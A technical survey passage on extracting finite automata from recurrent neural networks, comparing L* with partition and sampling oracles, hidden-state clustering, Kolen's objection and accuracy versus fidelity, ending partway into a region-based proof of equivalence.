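The DFA with 33,554,433 states is exactly equivalent to the 32-bit network, but it is a poor explanation. One sentence contains the same information: "The network counts a's minus b's and stops at 16,777,216."

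Rounding can also complicate a network whose exact language is simple. The earlier toy network with the update (h + x)/2 accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, so an automaton with two states is enough. After k 1s in a row, the network's hidden value is 1 − 1/2^k. In 32-bit floating point this is exact up to k = 24, but after the 25th 1 the computer rounds the value up to 1. A following 0 halves it to 1/2, just enough for the network to accept. The rounded network therefore accepts 25 1s followed by a 0, which the exact network rejects.

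Any DFA for the rounded network needs at least 26 states, because the prefixes made of 0, 1, 2, …, 25 ones must all lead to different states. To distinguish any two of them, we can append the same suffix to both, made of enough ones to bring the longer prefix to exactly 25 and then a 0. The network accepts the string with the longer prefix and rejects the other. Two states are provably enough for the ideal network, but not for the same network running on a 32-bit computer.

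## What does extraction with queries and counterexamples establish?

Because real computers round numbers, every network running on one has an exact DFA, but confirming that DFA from the number of bits alone would take strings too long for any computer to read. Extraction by queries uses far fewer strings. It combines Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds a hypothesis from the network's answers, with a search for counterexamples, which determines when to stop. L* is exact if the search is exact, but for a recurrent network the search is always approximate.

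### L* on the parity language

L* records the network's answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 if it rejects that string. Two prefixes with different rows can't be interchangeable, because adding some suffix in the table to both gives one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. L* therefore creates one state for each distinct row.

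For the parity network, the table starts with the prefix ε and the suffix ε. L* also fills in rows for the extensions 0 and 1 to determine where each symbol leads. The network accepts ε and 0 but rejects 1, so the row for 1 matches no existing state. The table is therefore not closed, so the hypothesis would have a transition to a state it doesn't have. L* fixes this by making 1 a state and querying the network on its extensions, 10 and 11.

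| Prefix | Entry for suffix ε | Role in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | state E |
| 1 | 0 | state O |
| 0 | 1 | from E, a 0 leads to E |
| 10 | 0 | from O, a 0 leads to O |
| 11 | 1 | from O, a 1 leads to E |

Every extension now matches a state, so the table is closed. It must also be consistent, meaning that if two state prefixes have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both must give equal rows again. The only two state prefixes here have different rows, so the table is consistent. L* proposes the two-state parity automaton after five membership queries. The five queried strings are also the conformance test suite for N = 2. A true equivalence oracle answers "yes", and L* stops.

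Parity is too easy to show the rest of the algorithm. Suppose instead that the network accepts a string if its number of 1s is divisible by 3. It accepts ε and 0, and rejects 1, 10 and 11. L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every string containing a 1. The oracle returns the counterexample 111, and L* adds its prefixes 11 and 111 to the table. The prefixes 1 and 11 have the same row, since the network rejects both. But adding a 1 to each gives 11, which the network rejects, and 111, which it accepts. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix 1 as a second column:

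| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

There are now three different rows, and the next hypothesis is the correct three-state automaton.

### The guarantee and its two assumptions

If the minimal DFA for the target language has n states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that the table has at most n different rows. Every counterexample forces at least one new row, because no other DFA with as few states as the rejected hypothesis fits the table. L* therefore proposes at most n automata, and the last one accepts exactly the target language. Its running time is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

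Much of the speed of L* comes from the oracle. A tester using only membership queries may need a billion of them to find a secret string of 30 symbols. But L* starts by proposing a one-state DFA that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret, so a true oracle reveals it in its first answer.

L* assumes that the target language is regular. This is false for the idealised network that counts a's and b's, so a correct oracle would keep returning counterexamples and the hypotheses would grow forever. L* also assumes that the oracle is always right, but no program can provide such an oracle for every idealised network.

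One run of the network can check any counterexample that a substitute oracle returns, but no such check exists when the oracle answers "yes". Only a wrong "yes" can therefore go undetected. The extracted states are distinct either way, because the rows that distinguish them record the network's actual outputs. The extracted DFA may have too few states, but it never has more than the network's language requires.

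### A second automaton as the oracle

Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden vectors to look for counterexamples. They divide the space of hidden vectors into groups and turn the groups into a DFA, following a method that Christian Omlin and Lee Giles published in 1996. The first vector found in each group determines whether the group accepts and where each symbol leads. They compare this DFA, called the abstraction, with the L* hypothesis. If the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which one is wrong about that string.

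The program explores the two automata side by side from their initial states. It pairs each group with the hypothesis state that the same string reaches, and it responds to what it finds as follows:

- If the network and the hypothesis classify the current string differently, the program returns that string to L* as a counterexample.
- If two strings u and v lead to the same group but to different hypothesis states, the program finds a suffix z that separates those states and runs the network on uz and vz. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If the hypothesis is right about both, u and v are not interchangeable for the network, so the program splits the group and starts exploring again.
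- If the exploration ends without a conflict, the program answers "yes".

The program begins with a single group of all hidden vectors. To split a group, it normally fits a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Each such split adds one group. Weiss and colleagues point out that concrete inputs to the network justify every split, just as they justify every state of the hypothesis.

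The parity network with one hidden number needs one split. At first, ε and 1 lead to the same group but to different hypothesis states, E and O. The network accepts ε and rejects 1, as the hypothesis predicts, so the program puts the hidden values 0 and 1 in separate groups. The next exploration finds no conflict, so the program returns "yes". This answer is provably correct here because each group contains only one reachable hidden value.

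### When both automata are wrong

In a larger network, a group usually contains many hidden vectors, and the abstraction follows only the first one, so the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

The switch machine, which reverses its answers after 50 symbols, gives the same five answers as the parity network, so L* again proposes the parity automaton. Suppose the program's first split sorts the hidden vectors by a + b, the sum of the two units that track parity. The next exploration runs the network on ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11, finds no conflict and ends. The program answers "yes", although the hypothesis and the abstraction are both wrong on every string of more than 50 symbols.

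More groups would help only to a limited extent, because the program explores onward from just one vector per group. With k groups, it reaches strings of at most k symbols. The empty suffix already separates E from O, so the program adds no symbols to these strings when it checks a conflict. It therefore can't find the switch with 50 groups or fewer. For the 49-unit network that switches after 8,388,607 symbols, it would need more than eight million groups.

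The safeguards that Weiss and colleagues use against stopping too early would not reliably expose a difference that appears only in long strings. One safeguard is a finer initial division of the network's state space, which splits it along ten dimensions at once and can produce up to 1,024 groups. Another is a final check on random strings, which have at most ten symbols.

Such a false "yes" also occurred with a trained network. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks, each trained on a different random DFA. In 36 cases the final automaton recognized exactly the training language. But for one LSTM network trained on a five-state language, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. They suggest making the first split finer if sampling shows that an accepted automaton is too simple, but this relies on a sample to check the oracle.

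### Random strings as the oracle

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine present a black-box method that combines L* with a simpler oracle. This oracle draws random strings and accepts the hypothesis if it matches the network on all of them.

Unlike the comparison with an abstraction, sampling comes with a numerical guarantee. In a recent version, da Silva and Yovine draw

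n(i) = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

test cases for the i-th equivalence query, by an analysis similar to Angluin's. Here e is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and d is the probability that the guarantee fails. With e = d = 0.01, the first query takes 530 strings and the tenth takes 1,154.

The formula limits the probability of accepting a bad hypothesis. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a share e of the strings under the sampling distribution, the probability that n independent draws all miss the error is less than (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). With n(i) draws, this bound is d/2^i. Over all the queries in a run, the probabilities add up to at most d/2 + d/4 + d/8 + …, which equals d. The term i ln 2 is needed because each new hypothesis is another chance to accept a bad one by luck.

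Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional strings than reducing the error rate. Lowering d from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the first query from 530 strings to 1,451, while lowering e by the same factor raises it to about 5.3 million. No finite number of draws corresponds to an error rate of zero.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the strings, so it doesn't cover lengths that the sampler never draws. If the network is the switch machine and the sampler draws no string longer than 50 symbols, L* will propose the parity automaton and the oracle will accept it. A sampler that draws lengths uniformly from 1 to 100 will almost certainly find a counterexample within a few draws.

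A tester who wants to know about long strings must therefore include them in the distribution. But Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made L*'s hypothesis much larger without making it generalise well, so their program returns the shortest counterexample available.

### Partition against sampling

In the 2018 paper and its 2022 extension, Weiss and colleagues experimented mostly on two-layer networks with hidden sizes from 50 to 500. The results are now old, and the running times are a poor guide to speed on current hardware. But the experiments remain the most detailed comparison of the two oracles on the same networks among the work discussed here.

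Sampling did well on easy languages. With up to 1,000 random strings per query, it recovered all seven Tomita grammars from the trained GRU networks in about ten seconds each. The partition method took less than one second, but for three of the seven grammars its first counterexample came from the random strings it tests as a precaution.

The two methods gave different results on balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues compared them on an LSTM network and on the GRU network from the earlier example, where random sampling reached only two levels of nesting. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. L* ran for up to 400 seconds with each oracle.

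| Network | Oracle | Counterexamples found | Deepest nesting handled | Agreement with the network on its training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

The partition oracle found short, regular counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), each within 14 seconds. For the LSTM network, the random sampler took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample, a 24-symbol string of mostly irrelevant letters.

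Almost every counterexample from the partition oracle led L* to produce a DFA that handled one more level of nesting. A DFA that handles nesting up to depth k needs k + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to k and one for strings that can no longer be balanced. The automata therefore grew steadily, and they would have kept growing forever with an idealised network that had learned the language perfectly.

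The GRU network had not learned balanced parentheses perfectly. The ninth counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, and after that the extracted automaton no longer matched balanced parentheses at any depth. The random sampler found no such string.

### Perfect test scores and unfinished extractions

The method was most informative about networks that seemed to have no errors. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks on regular languages until each scored 100% on its training strings and on 2,000 test strings. They then ran the extraction for 400 seconds, but the hypothesis and the abstraction never matched for any of the networks.

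| Training language | Strings that the network wrongly accepted | Last DFA proposed | Agreement with the network on its training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple email addresses | 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | 134 states | little better than chance |
| the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11, blw11, drxr11 | 118 states | 100% |
| lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | lists with no closing bracket | 441 states | 100% |

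In the digit experiment, L* proposed the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. The automaton agreed with the network on all 22,000 training and test strings, but after another 85 seconds of searching, the partition oracle found that the network accepted aca11, which contains none of the digits from 2 to 5.

For the email network, the partition method found the error 25.net in 1.6 seconds. In 400 seconds, the random sampler found no counterexample beyond the valid address that both methods received at the start. But the partition method did not produce a usable description of the network either. L* proposed the 134-state DFA after 178 seconds, received another counterexample about four seconds later, and was still working on its next hypothesis when time ran out.

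A DFA can have 134 justified states and still predict the network's answers badly. The states are justified because, for any two of their prefixes, the table contains a suffix that leads the network to give different answers. The transitions are less certain because L* treats two prefixes as the same state if no suffix in the table separates them, and a complicated network may have many separating suffixes that L* hasn't tried yet. This proves that any DFA for the network's language needs at least 134 states, but the extracted DFA's predictions outside the table are only guesses.

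Allowing more time for extraction only slightly improved the DFA's agreement with the network. Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks on random ten-state languages over ten symbols. The networks learned these languages only partly, with average test accuracies between 74% and 79%. For the GRU networks of hidden size 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA size from 132 states to 830, but agreement with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols rose only from 86% to 89%.

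L* was the bottleneck. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run, L* took at least 314 seconds to produce a single new hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient variant could help. They also describe L* as intolerant of noise, because it has to reproduce a network's isolated errors as faithfully as the network's general rules.

Extraction went much better when the networks had learned their languages well. Weiss and colleagues trained 180 networks on 30 random languages with five or ten states, and most extractions finished within 30 seconds. In every setting, L* needed at most six counterexamples per network on average, and no counterexample was longer than 20 symbols. The automata usually also matched their networks on random strings of 1,000 symbols, so the networks probably behaved like finite automata on strings much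 longer than the counterexamples.

### Newer partition oracles

Researchers still use both kinds of oracle. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud keep L* and the partition but divide the space of hidden vectors with flat boundaries, which take less computation than support vector machines. They also try starting from clusters of hidden vectors to reduce the number of later splits.

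The equivalence query compares the hypothesis DFA with the partition on every string up to the length of the longest training string. At each step, it also compares the DFA with the network's classification. If the program completes this comparison without finding a disagreement, the DFA and the network agree on all strings up to that length. With two symbols and training strings of up to 20 symbols, there are about two million strings to check, which is feasible. If the training strings have up to 100 symbols, there are about 2.5 × 10^30, so any practical run would have to skip most of them.

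A December 2025 proposal by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, extends the approach to networks that output a number for each string, such as a probability. It replaces the observation table with a table of numbers called a Hankel matrix, whose rank corresponds to the number of different rows in L*. If the full infinite matrix has finite rank r, the smallest weighted automaton for the network has r states. For parity, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the suffixes ε and 1, so the rank is 2.

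A partition of the hidden vectors again supplies the equivalence query. The program is meant to stop when it finds no difference larger than a chosen tolerance, or when it runs out of time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues state that the method can't establish exact equivalence, and they had not yet implemented it.

### Newer sampling oracles

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to sequences of numbers, such as daily prices. It extracts register automata, which can store a few numbers from the input and compare later numbers with them. For example, an automaton with one register can recognise a strictly increasing sequence.

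In the experiments, their oracle draws 600 fresh sequences and accepts an automaton that disagrees with the network on at most 30 of them. One such check guarantees, with 95% confidence, at least 90% agreement under the sampling distribution. If the rule allowed no disagreements, 29 sequences would be enough for the same guarantee. Tolerating disagreements requires a larger sample, but it lets the oracle accept an automaton that ignores a network's occasional errors, which L* can't do.

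Hong and colleagues state that acceptance does not mean exact equivalence. They also check whether small changes to a sequence would change the automaton's output. This check is exact for the automaton, but the same changes may still alter the network's output when they don't alter the automaton's.

They build their automata with a program that makes random changes to a candidate and mostly keeps those that improve its score on labelled examples, rather than with L*. On one of their test languages, which requires even numbers of both a's and b's, this search reached only 79% accuracy after more than 12 minutes, although the neural networks scored 100%. Weiss and colleagues had used L* to extract an automaton for a very similar language, the fifth Tomita grammar, in less than a second.

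For languages with nested brackets, da Silva and Yovine draw random trees instead of strings. Their work builds on a 2021 method by Benoît Barbot and colleagues, in which the learner records badly bracketed strings as rejected without running the network on them. This shortcut did no harm on 15 languages that contain only well-bracketed strings, because the target rejected the string in all 24,228 queries that da Silva and Yovine made about badly bracketed strings.

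The result was very different for a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. With the shortcut in place, the learner extracted exactly the intended grammar after 136 membership queries. But da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on 78 of the badly bracketed strings that the learner had rejected automatically, and it accepted 33 of them. When the learner used the transformer's real answers instead, it made 12,001 queries on badly bracketed strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them.

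The sampling guarantee did not rule out these errors because it covered agreement between the extracted automaton and the recorded answers, which included the automatic rejections. Da Silva and Yovine caution that the learner chose the badly bracketed strings as it ran, so the counts don't give an error rate for such strings in general. But a single badly bracketed string that the transformer accepts is enough to prove that its language differs from the extracted grammar's.

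## What does grouping the hidden states establish?

In extraction by queries, the network's answers define the states of the automaton, and the hidden vectors only help in the search for counterexamples. An older family of methods instead divides the hidden vectors into finitely many groups, makes each group a state, and records where each symbol leads from each state. How well the resulting DFA matches the network depends on whether the vectors in each group behave alike, and these methods mostly assume that they do.

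Most of the experiments below date from the early 1990s to 2024, and their networks had no more than about 100 hidden units. Researchers were still publishing new versions of the method in 2025 and 2026.

### Cells and their representatives

The best-known early version comes from Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks have hidden values between 0 and 1. The procedure cuts this range into q equal intervals for each unit, so d units give q^d cells. Eight units give 256 cells for q = 2 and 6,561 for q = 3. The program then explores the cells:

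- It makes the cell of the initial vector the initial state.
- For each symbol, it computes the next vector and finds that vector's cell.
- If the cell is new, it becomes a state, and the vector that got there first represents it from then on.
- If the cell is already a state, the program records the transition and follows that path no further.

The search ends when it reaches no new cells. It visits only the cells that its representatives reach, usually a small fraction of the q^d cells. A state accepts if the output unit of its representative is above 1/2. A minimisation algorithm then removes surplus states.

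Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles look for the smallest q whose DFA classifies the whole training set correctly. They want the DFA that best approximates the unknown grammar behind the training data, which may not be the DFA that best predicts the network.

### A DFA for every network

The search follows each symbol out of each cell only once, and there are finitely many cells, so it always ends and returns a DFA, even if no DFA matches the network.

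For example, suppose we divide the totals of the network that counts a's minus b's and accepts at 0 into negative, zero and positive groups. From 0, an a leads to 1, which becomes the representative of the positive group. From 1, an a leads to 2, which is also positive, and a b leads back to 0. The negative group works the same way, so the search ends with three states. But the positive group also contains 2, from which a b leads to 1, not 0. The search never checks this because it only follows transitions from 1. As a result, its DFA accepts aab, which the network rejects.

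Smaller groups only move the error to longer strings. With a separate group for each total from −4 to 4, the search produces the 11-state capped counter described earlier, which wrongly accepts six a's followed by five b's.

Smaller cells can even make the result worse. The toy network with the update (h + x)/2 accepts when h is at least 1/2, so it accepts exactly the strings that end in 1. With q = 2, the search finds the correct two-state DFA. With q = 3, it finds this one:

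| Cell | Representative | On 0 | On 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low (below 1/3) | 0 | 0, low | 1/2, middle | no |
| middle (1/3 to 2/3) | 1/2 | 1/4, low | 3/4, high | yes |
| high (above 2/3) | 3/4 | 3/8, middle | 7/8, high | yes |

The string 110 takes the network to 3/8, so the network rejects it. But 3/8 lies in the middle cell, whose representative is 1/2, so the DFA accepts the string. The boundary between accepting and rejecting runs through the middle of that cell. This DFA is wrong about one in six long random strings, and a short test would reveal the errors.

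The size of such a DFA therefore proves nothing about the network's language. The search found three states here, although two are enough, and it also found three for the counting network, whose language no finite number of states can capture. In L*, by contrast, the network's answers prove that every state is needed.

### Clusters instead of a grid

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of units, so later work mostly uses clustering. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) run the network on a set of strings and collect its hidden vectors. They sort the vectors into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. For each group and symbol, they count which groups the vectors move to next and keep only the most frequent.

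The counts in this procedure show when vectors in the same group go to different states on the same symbol, but the procedure keeps only the most common transition. If 90 vectors in a group go to one state on a given symbol and 10 go to another, the DFA sends them all to the first.

Wang and colleagues note that k-means may merge two true states into one group when K, the number of groups, is too small. The merged group then appears to have two successors for the same symbol, even though the network is deterministic. A larger K reduces this problem, and minimisation can remove the extra states later.

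### Kolen's objection

Kolen objected to the whole approach in *Fool's Gold* (1993). Two strings belong in the same state only if they are interchangeable, but grouping puts them together because their hidden vectors are close. In some systems, nearby points move apart exponentially while staying inside a bounded region, which is called sensitivity to initial conditions. In such systems, some groups will contain points with different futures, however small the groups are.

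One of the maps Kolen uses is 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. If two values start at 0.30 and 0.31, the gap between them doubles at each step, and after six steps they are 0.20 and 0.84.

We can turn this map into a toy acceptor. It reads strings of a's, starts with the hidden number √2 − 1 (about 0.414), doubles it mod 1 at every a, and accepts when it is at least 1/2. The hidden number goes 0.414, 0.828, 0.657, 0.314, 0.627, 0.255, 0.510, 0.019, 0.039, and so on. The answers are the binary digits of √2 − 1, which never settle into a repeating pattern because the number is irrational. A DFA that reads only a's must eventually repeat its answers, so no DFA matches this machine. Omlin and Giles's procedure returns one anyway:

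| Number of cells | States in the DFA | The DFA's answers for ε, a, aa, … | Shortest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no, then always yes | 3 a's |
| 4 | 3 | no, yes, yes, repeated | 5 a's |
| 8 or 16 | 4 | no, yes, then yes, no, repeated | 8 a's |

Each of these automata is small, and none of them shows that the machine has no finite-state description. The DFA is the same with 16 cells as with 8, so a tester might take the agreement as a sign that the extraction had converged.

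(On a real computer the toy acceptor behaves differently. A 32-bit floating-point number runs out of stored digits after at most 25 doublings, and the value then stays at 0.)

Kolen shows that an ordinary network can behave like this too. He iterated a network of three tanh units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, and after fifty steps they had spread over the whole region the network visits.

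He also argues that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex a system looks. For example, suppose a point moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The records from many such points, moving at different speeds, form a context-free language that no DFA can recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records form a language that is not even context-free.

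This second argument is weaker for an RNN-acceptor. The network's classifier fixes which strings it accepts, and the person extracting a DFA can't change that by grouping the hidden states differently. The argument about diverging vectors still applies in full.

### Do trained networks form clusters?

The usual reply is that a network trained on a regular language tends not to behave like the doubling map. Omlin and Giles plotted the hidden vectors of a four-unit network trained to reject strings with three 0s in a row, which fell into visible clusters. They report that the clusters tend to be well separated in networks that do well on unseen strings. They hypothesize that these clusters correspond to the states of a DFA.

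Wang and colleagues tested Kolen's concern more systematically. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, they trained ten second-order networks, each with a different random initial hidden vector, and extracted a DFA from each network with every K from 3 to 15. Depending on the grammar, 50% to 100% of the 130 extractions gave a DFA with a perfect test score, averaging 75%. Many of the failures occurred with K below 8. They concluded that the initial conditions had very little effect on extraction.

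Kolen's concern is that two nearby vectors inside one trained network may drift apart. Wang and colleagues changed the starting vector before training, so their result shows that training from many starting points tends to produce networks that are easy to cluster. It doesn't show that a particular network keeps nearby vectors together on long strings.

There is some evidence that a DFA extracted by grouping hidden states often doesn't match the network on long strings. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight units each on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state DFA. On average, the networks misclassified 0.84% of all strings of up to 15 symbols, but 4.61% of random strings of 100 symbols. Omlin and Giles attribute the increase to the networks' internal states becoming unstable as strings get longer. An extracted DFA's states don't become unstable, so it can't reproduce the errors that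 the instability causes.

Merging two vectors is fully justified when they are identical, because, as van Rossem and Saxe point out, the update function then sends both to the same vector for every future symbol. But in practice a program merges vectors that are only close, and under the doubling map, for example, a gap of 0.01 can matter six symbols later.

Tests on held-out strings catch some of these errors, including the one-in-six error of the three-cell DFA above, but like any finite sample they can miss others.

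### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid choosing the number of groups in advance. They draw a sample of strings and build a prefix tree, with one state for every prefix of every string. Each state stores the network's answer and its hidden vector for that prefix. The program then merges two states if they meet both of these conditions:

- the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both;
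- the cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number chosen by the user.

The merged state takes over the transitions of both original states. This creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings that were not in the sample. The automaton is then minimised as usual.

The condition on the answers compares only the answers at the two states, not at their successors. Suppose the network rejects both a and b, accepts aa and rejects ba. If the vectors for a and b are close enough, the program merges their states, and the merged state has two conflicting successors for the symbol a. The merged automaton can therefore contradict the sample it was built from. This seems to have happened on the second Tomita language, the repetitions of ab. With κ = 0.5, the program merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string, whereas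 κ = 0.01 gave a redundant automaton that minimised to the correct one.

A mathematical argument supports a small κ. A tanh unit is saturated when its value is close to −1 or 1. If all d units were fully saturated, the network could have at most 2^d hidden vectors and would be a finite automaton. Now scale every vector to length 1:

- Two different saturated vectors are at least 2/√d apart, since at least one entry changes from 1/√d to −1/√d.
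- Two vectors whose cosine is at least 1 − κ are at most √(2κ) apart.
- If each of them also lies within ε of its saturated version, the saturated versions are at most √(2κ) + 2ε apart.

If that last sum is less than 2/√d, the two saturated versions must be the same vector, and merging the states is correct for the saturated network. With 100 units and κ = 0.01, this holds when ε is below about 0.029. Merrill and Tsilivis got good results without needing to measure ε, so the argument motivates the method more than it certifies any of their automata. It also does not cover the trained network itself, whose small deviations from saturation could still add up over a long string.

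They tested the method on Elman networks with 100 hidden units that had reached 100% accuracy on the Tomita languages. A prefix tree built from 300 strings of ten symbols was enough to recover the correct DFA for the first six languages in all five runs. For the seventh, they recovered the correct DFA in three of the five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.62% on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. Their k-means baseline also recovered the first six, but it reached only 57.35% on the seventh, where its smallest DFA had a single state.

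Merrill and Tsilivis found that extraction became easier when they kept training a network that already had a perfect score. For the sixth Tomita language, the network's accuracy on the development set was 100% after both 2 and 20 epochs, but they needed a much smaller sample to extract the correct DFA after 20. For the first six Tomita languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued, although with some sharp jumps upward. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how cleanly a network's hidden vectors group into states. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that further training increases the weights and so pushes the units towards saturation.

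### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to score an extracted DFA. Its accuracy is the share of strings on which it gives the right answer for the target language. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the network. Since there are only two possible answers, the DFA and the network disagree on a string exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. On any set of strings, therefore,

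disagreement = error of the network + error of the DFA − 2 × share on which both are wrong.

A perfectly accurate DFA disagrees with the network on every string the network gets wrong. A DFA that copies a network with a 10% error rate has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Replacing it with the correct DFA for the target language raises accuracy to 100% and lowers fidelity to 90%.

In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a network on the fourth Tomita grammar, which forbids the substring 000, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 40 epochs, the network scored 100% on test strings in that range but only about 1% on strings of 200 symbols, where the DFA extracted from it scored 100%. (The table is headed as showing errors, but in the text a value of 1.0 means perfect accuracy.) The extraction therefore recovered the grammar, but the DFA disagreed with its own network on about 99% of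 the long strings.

An extracted automaton can outperform its network even when it is incorrect. Wang and colleagues trained two networks with nine hidden units on the third and fourth grammars until they scored 100% on short strings. The extracted DFAs scored 93% and 98% on the same strings, so they disagreed with their networks on 7% and 2% of the strings. On test strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks became less accurate as length increased, while the DFAs became more accurate and ended up outperforming the networks.

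The test itself is part of the explanation, because the correct DFA rejects a larger share of strings as they get longer. The fourth grammar accepts only strings that don't contain 000. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of 200 symbols meet that condition, so a DFA that rejects everything would score almost 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the growing share of rejected strings favoured their DFAs.

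Grouping can also reveal a real quirk of a network. Several of the automata that Wang and colleagues extracted had extra states that enforced a minimum length of three symbols, because none of the training strings were shorter. The automaton for the seventh grammar had seven states instead of five.

### Clustering against L*

Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of the two families in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MIRNNs, which approximate second-order networks with less computation. The languages were the seven Tomita grammars and four Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of 2, 3, 6 or 8 kinds. Training strings had 2 to 50 symbols, and one of the two test sets had strings of 51 to 100. They ran every setting with ten random seeds.

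The abstract gives 3,600 networks and 18,000 automata from clustering, while the text gives 3,200 and 16,000. An appendix lists two Dyck languages instead of four, which would explain the difference of 400 networks and 2,000 automata. Two languages, each with four network types, five sizes and ten seeds, make 400 networks, and clustering produces five automata per network.

On fully trained Tomita networks, clustering and L* gave automata of similar accuracy but very different sizes. The DFA for the fifth Tomita language has four states. Clustering gave fewer than ten for most seeds, but the largest automata from L* had more than 200. Dave and colleagues also stopped training some networks early, when their validation accuracy was between 85% and 90%. According to the abstract, L* gave automata with more than 100 states on such networks for the fifth and sixth languages. For the third and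 seventh, L* failed to extract a valid DFA from LSTM and GRU networks. On the Dyck languages, some automata from L* did worse than random guessing.

Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method, especially for imperfect networks. Their results support this for recovering the target language, but they score the automata on that language and not on agreement with the network. None of the partly trained networks scored above 90%, so a DFA that is right about the language must disagree with its network on at least 10% of the test strings. A network with that many errors may well need a DFA with more than 100 states, in which case the size of the automata L* extracts reflects the network's actual complexity. These large automata may still predict their networks badly, as the 134-state DFA for the email network did. Settling this would require comparing the automata with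 the networks' own answers.

The selection procedure also favoured clustering. For each network, Dave and colleagues extracted five automata with increasing numbers of clusters and kept the one that did best on a validation set, but they made only one attempt with L*.

### Grouping in 2025 and 2026

Slimi and colleagues, who extend state merging to inputs that are real numbers, do measure fidelity. They first tried their method on the ordinary Tomita languages. Their networks for the second and seventh languages were 100% accurate, but the extracted automata agreed with them on only 75.08% and 81.83% of strings. For the second language, every disagreement was a string that the network accepted and the automaton rejected. For the seventh, most were strings that the automaton accepted and the network rejected. On versions of the languages with real numbers as symbols, the networks scored between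 95.91% and 99.98%, while fidelity ranged from 62.75% to 99.14%. Slimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to too small a sample, which had 1,000 sequences of at most 20 symbols.

To make grouping work better, Ginn and colleagues add a training penalty for updates that stretch the distances between hidden vectors. If an update always shrinks distances, two vectors that start close together get closer with each symbol, unlike in the doubling map, where they move apart. The penalty encourages this shrinking but doesn't guarantee it.

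They also treat conflicts inside a cluster more carefully than earlier k-means methods. If two destinations for the same symbol both occur more often than a set threshold, the program uses a classifier to split the cluster, much as Weiss and colleagues do in their refinement step. It still discards destinations below the threshold.

Ginn and colleagues judge their transducers by accuracy on held-out words, not by agreement with the network. Kolen had already exempted this case from his objection, because the network's actual dynamics may not matter if the network is only a means of getting a finite-state machine. The transducer extracted for inflecting Cebuano words was 86.5% accurate, the same as a handmade one, but it had 280 states compared with the handmade one's 30.

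## When can agreement be proved for strings of every length?

Grouping hidden vectors gives an exact DFA if the vectors in each group behave alike. For some networks, one can prove this from the update rule, and the proof covers strings of every length, including untested ones.

### A proof by regions

Take an RNN-acceptor with initial vector h(0), update function g and classifier f, and a DFA with transition function δ. Assign to each DFA state q a region C(q), which is a set of hidden vectors, so that three conditions hold:

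- start: h(0) lies in the region of the initial state;
- update: for every state q, symbol a and vector h in C(q), the vector g(h, a) lies in C(δ(q, a));
- answer: f accepts every vector in C(q) if q is accepting, and rejects every vector in C(q) if q is rejecting.

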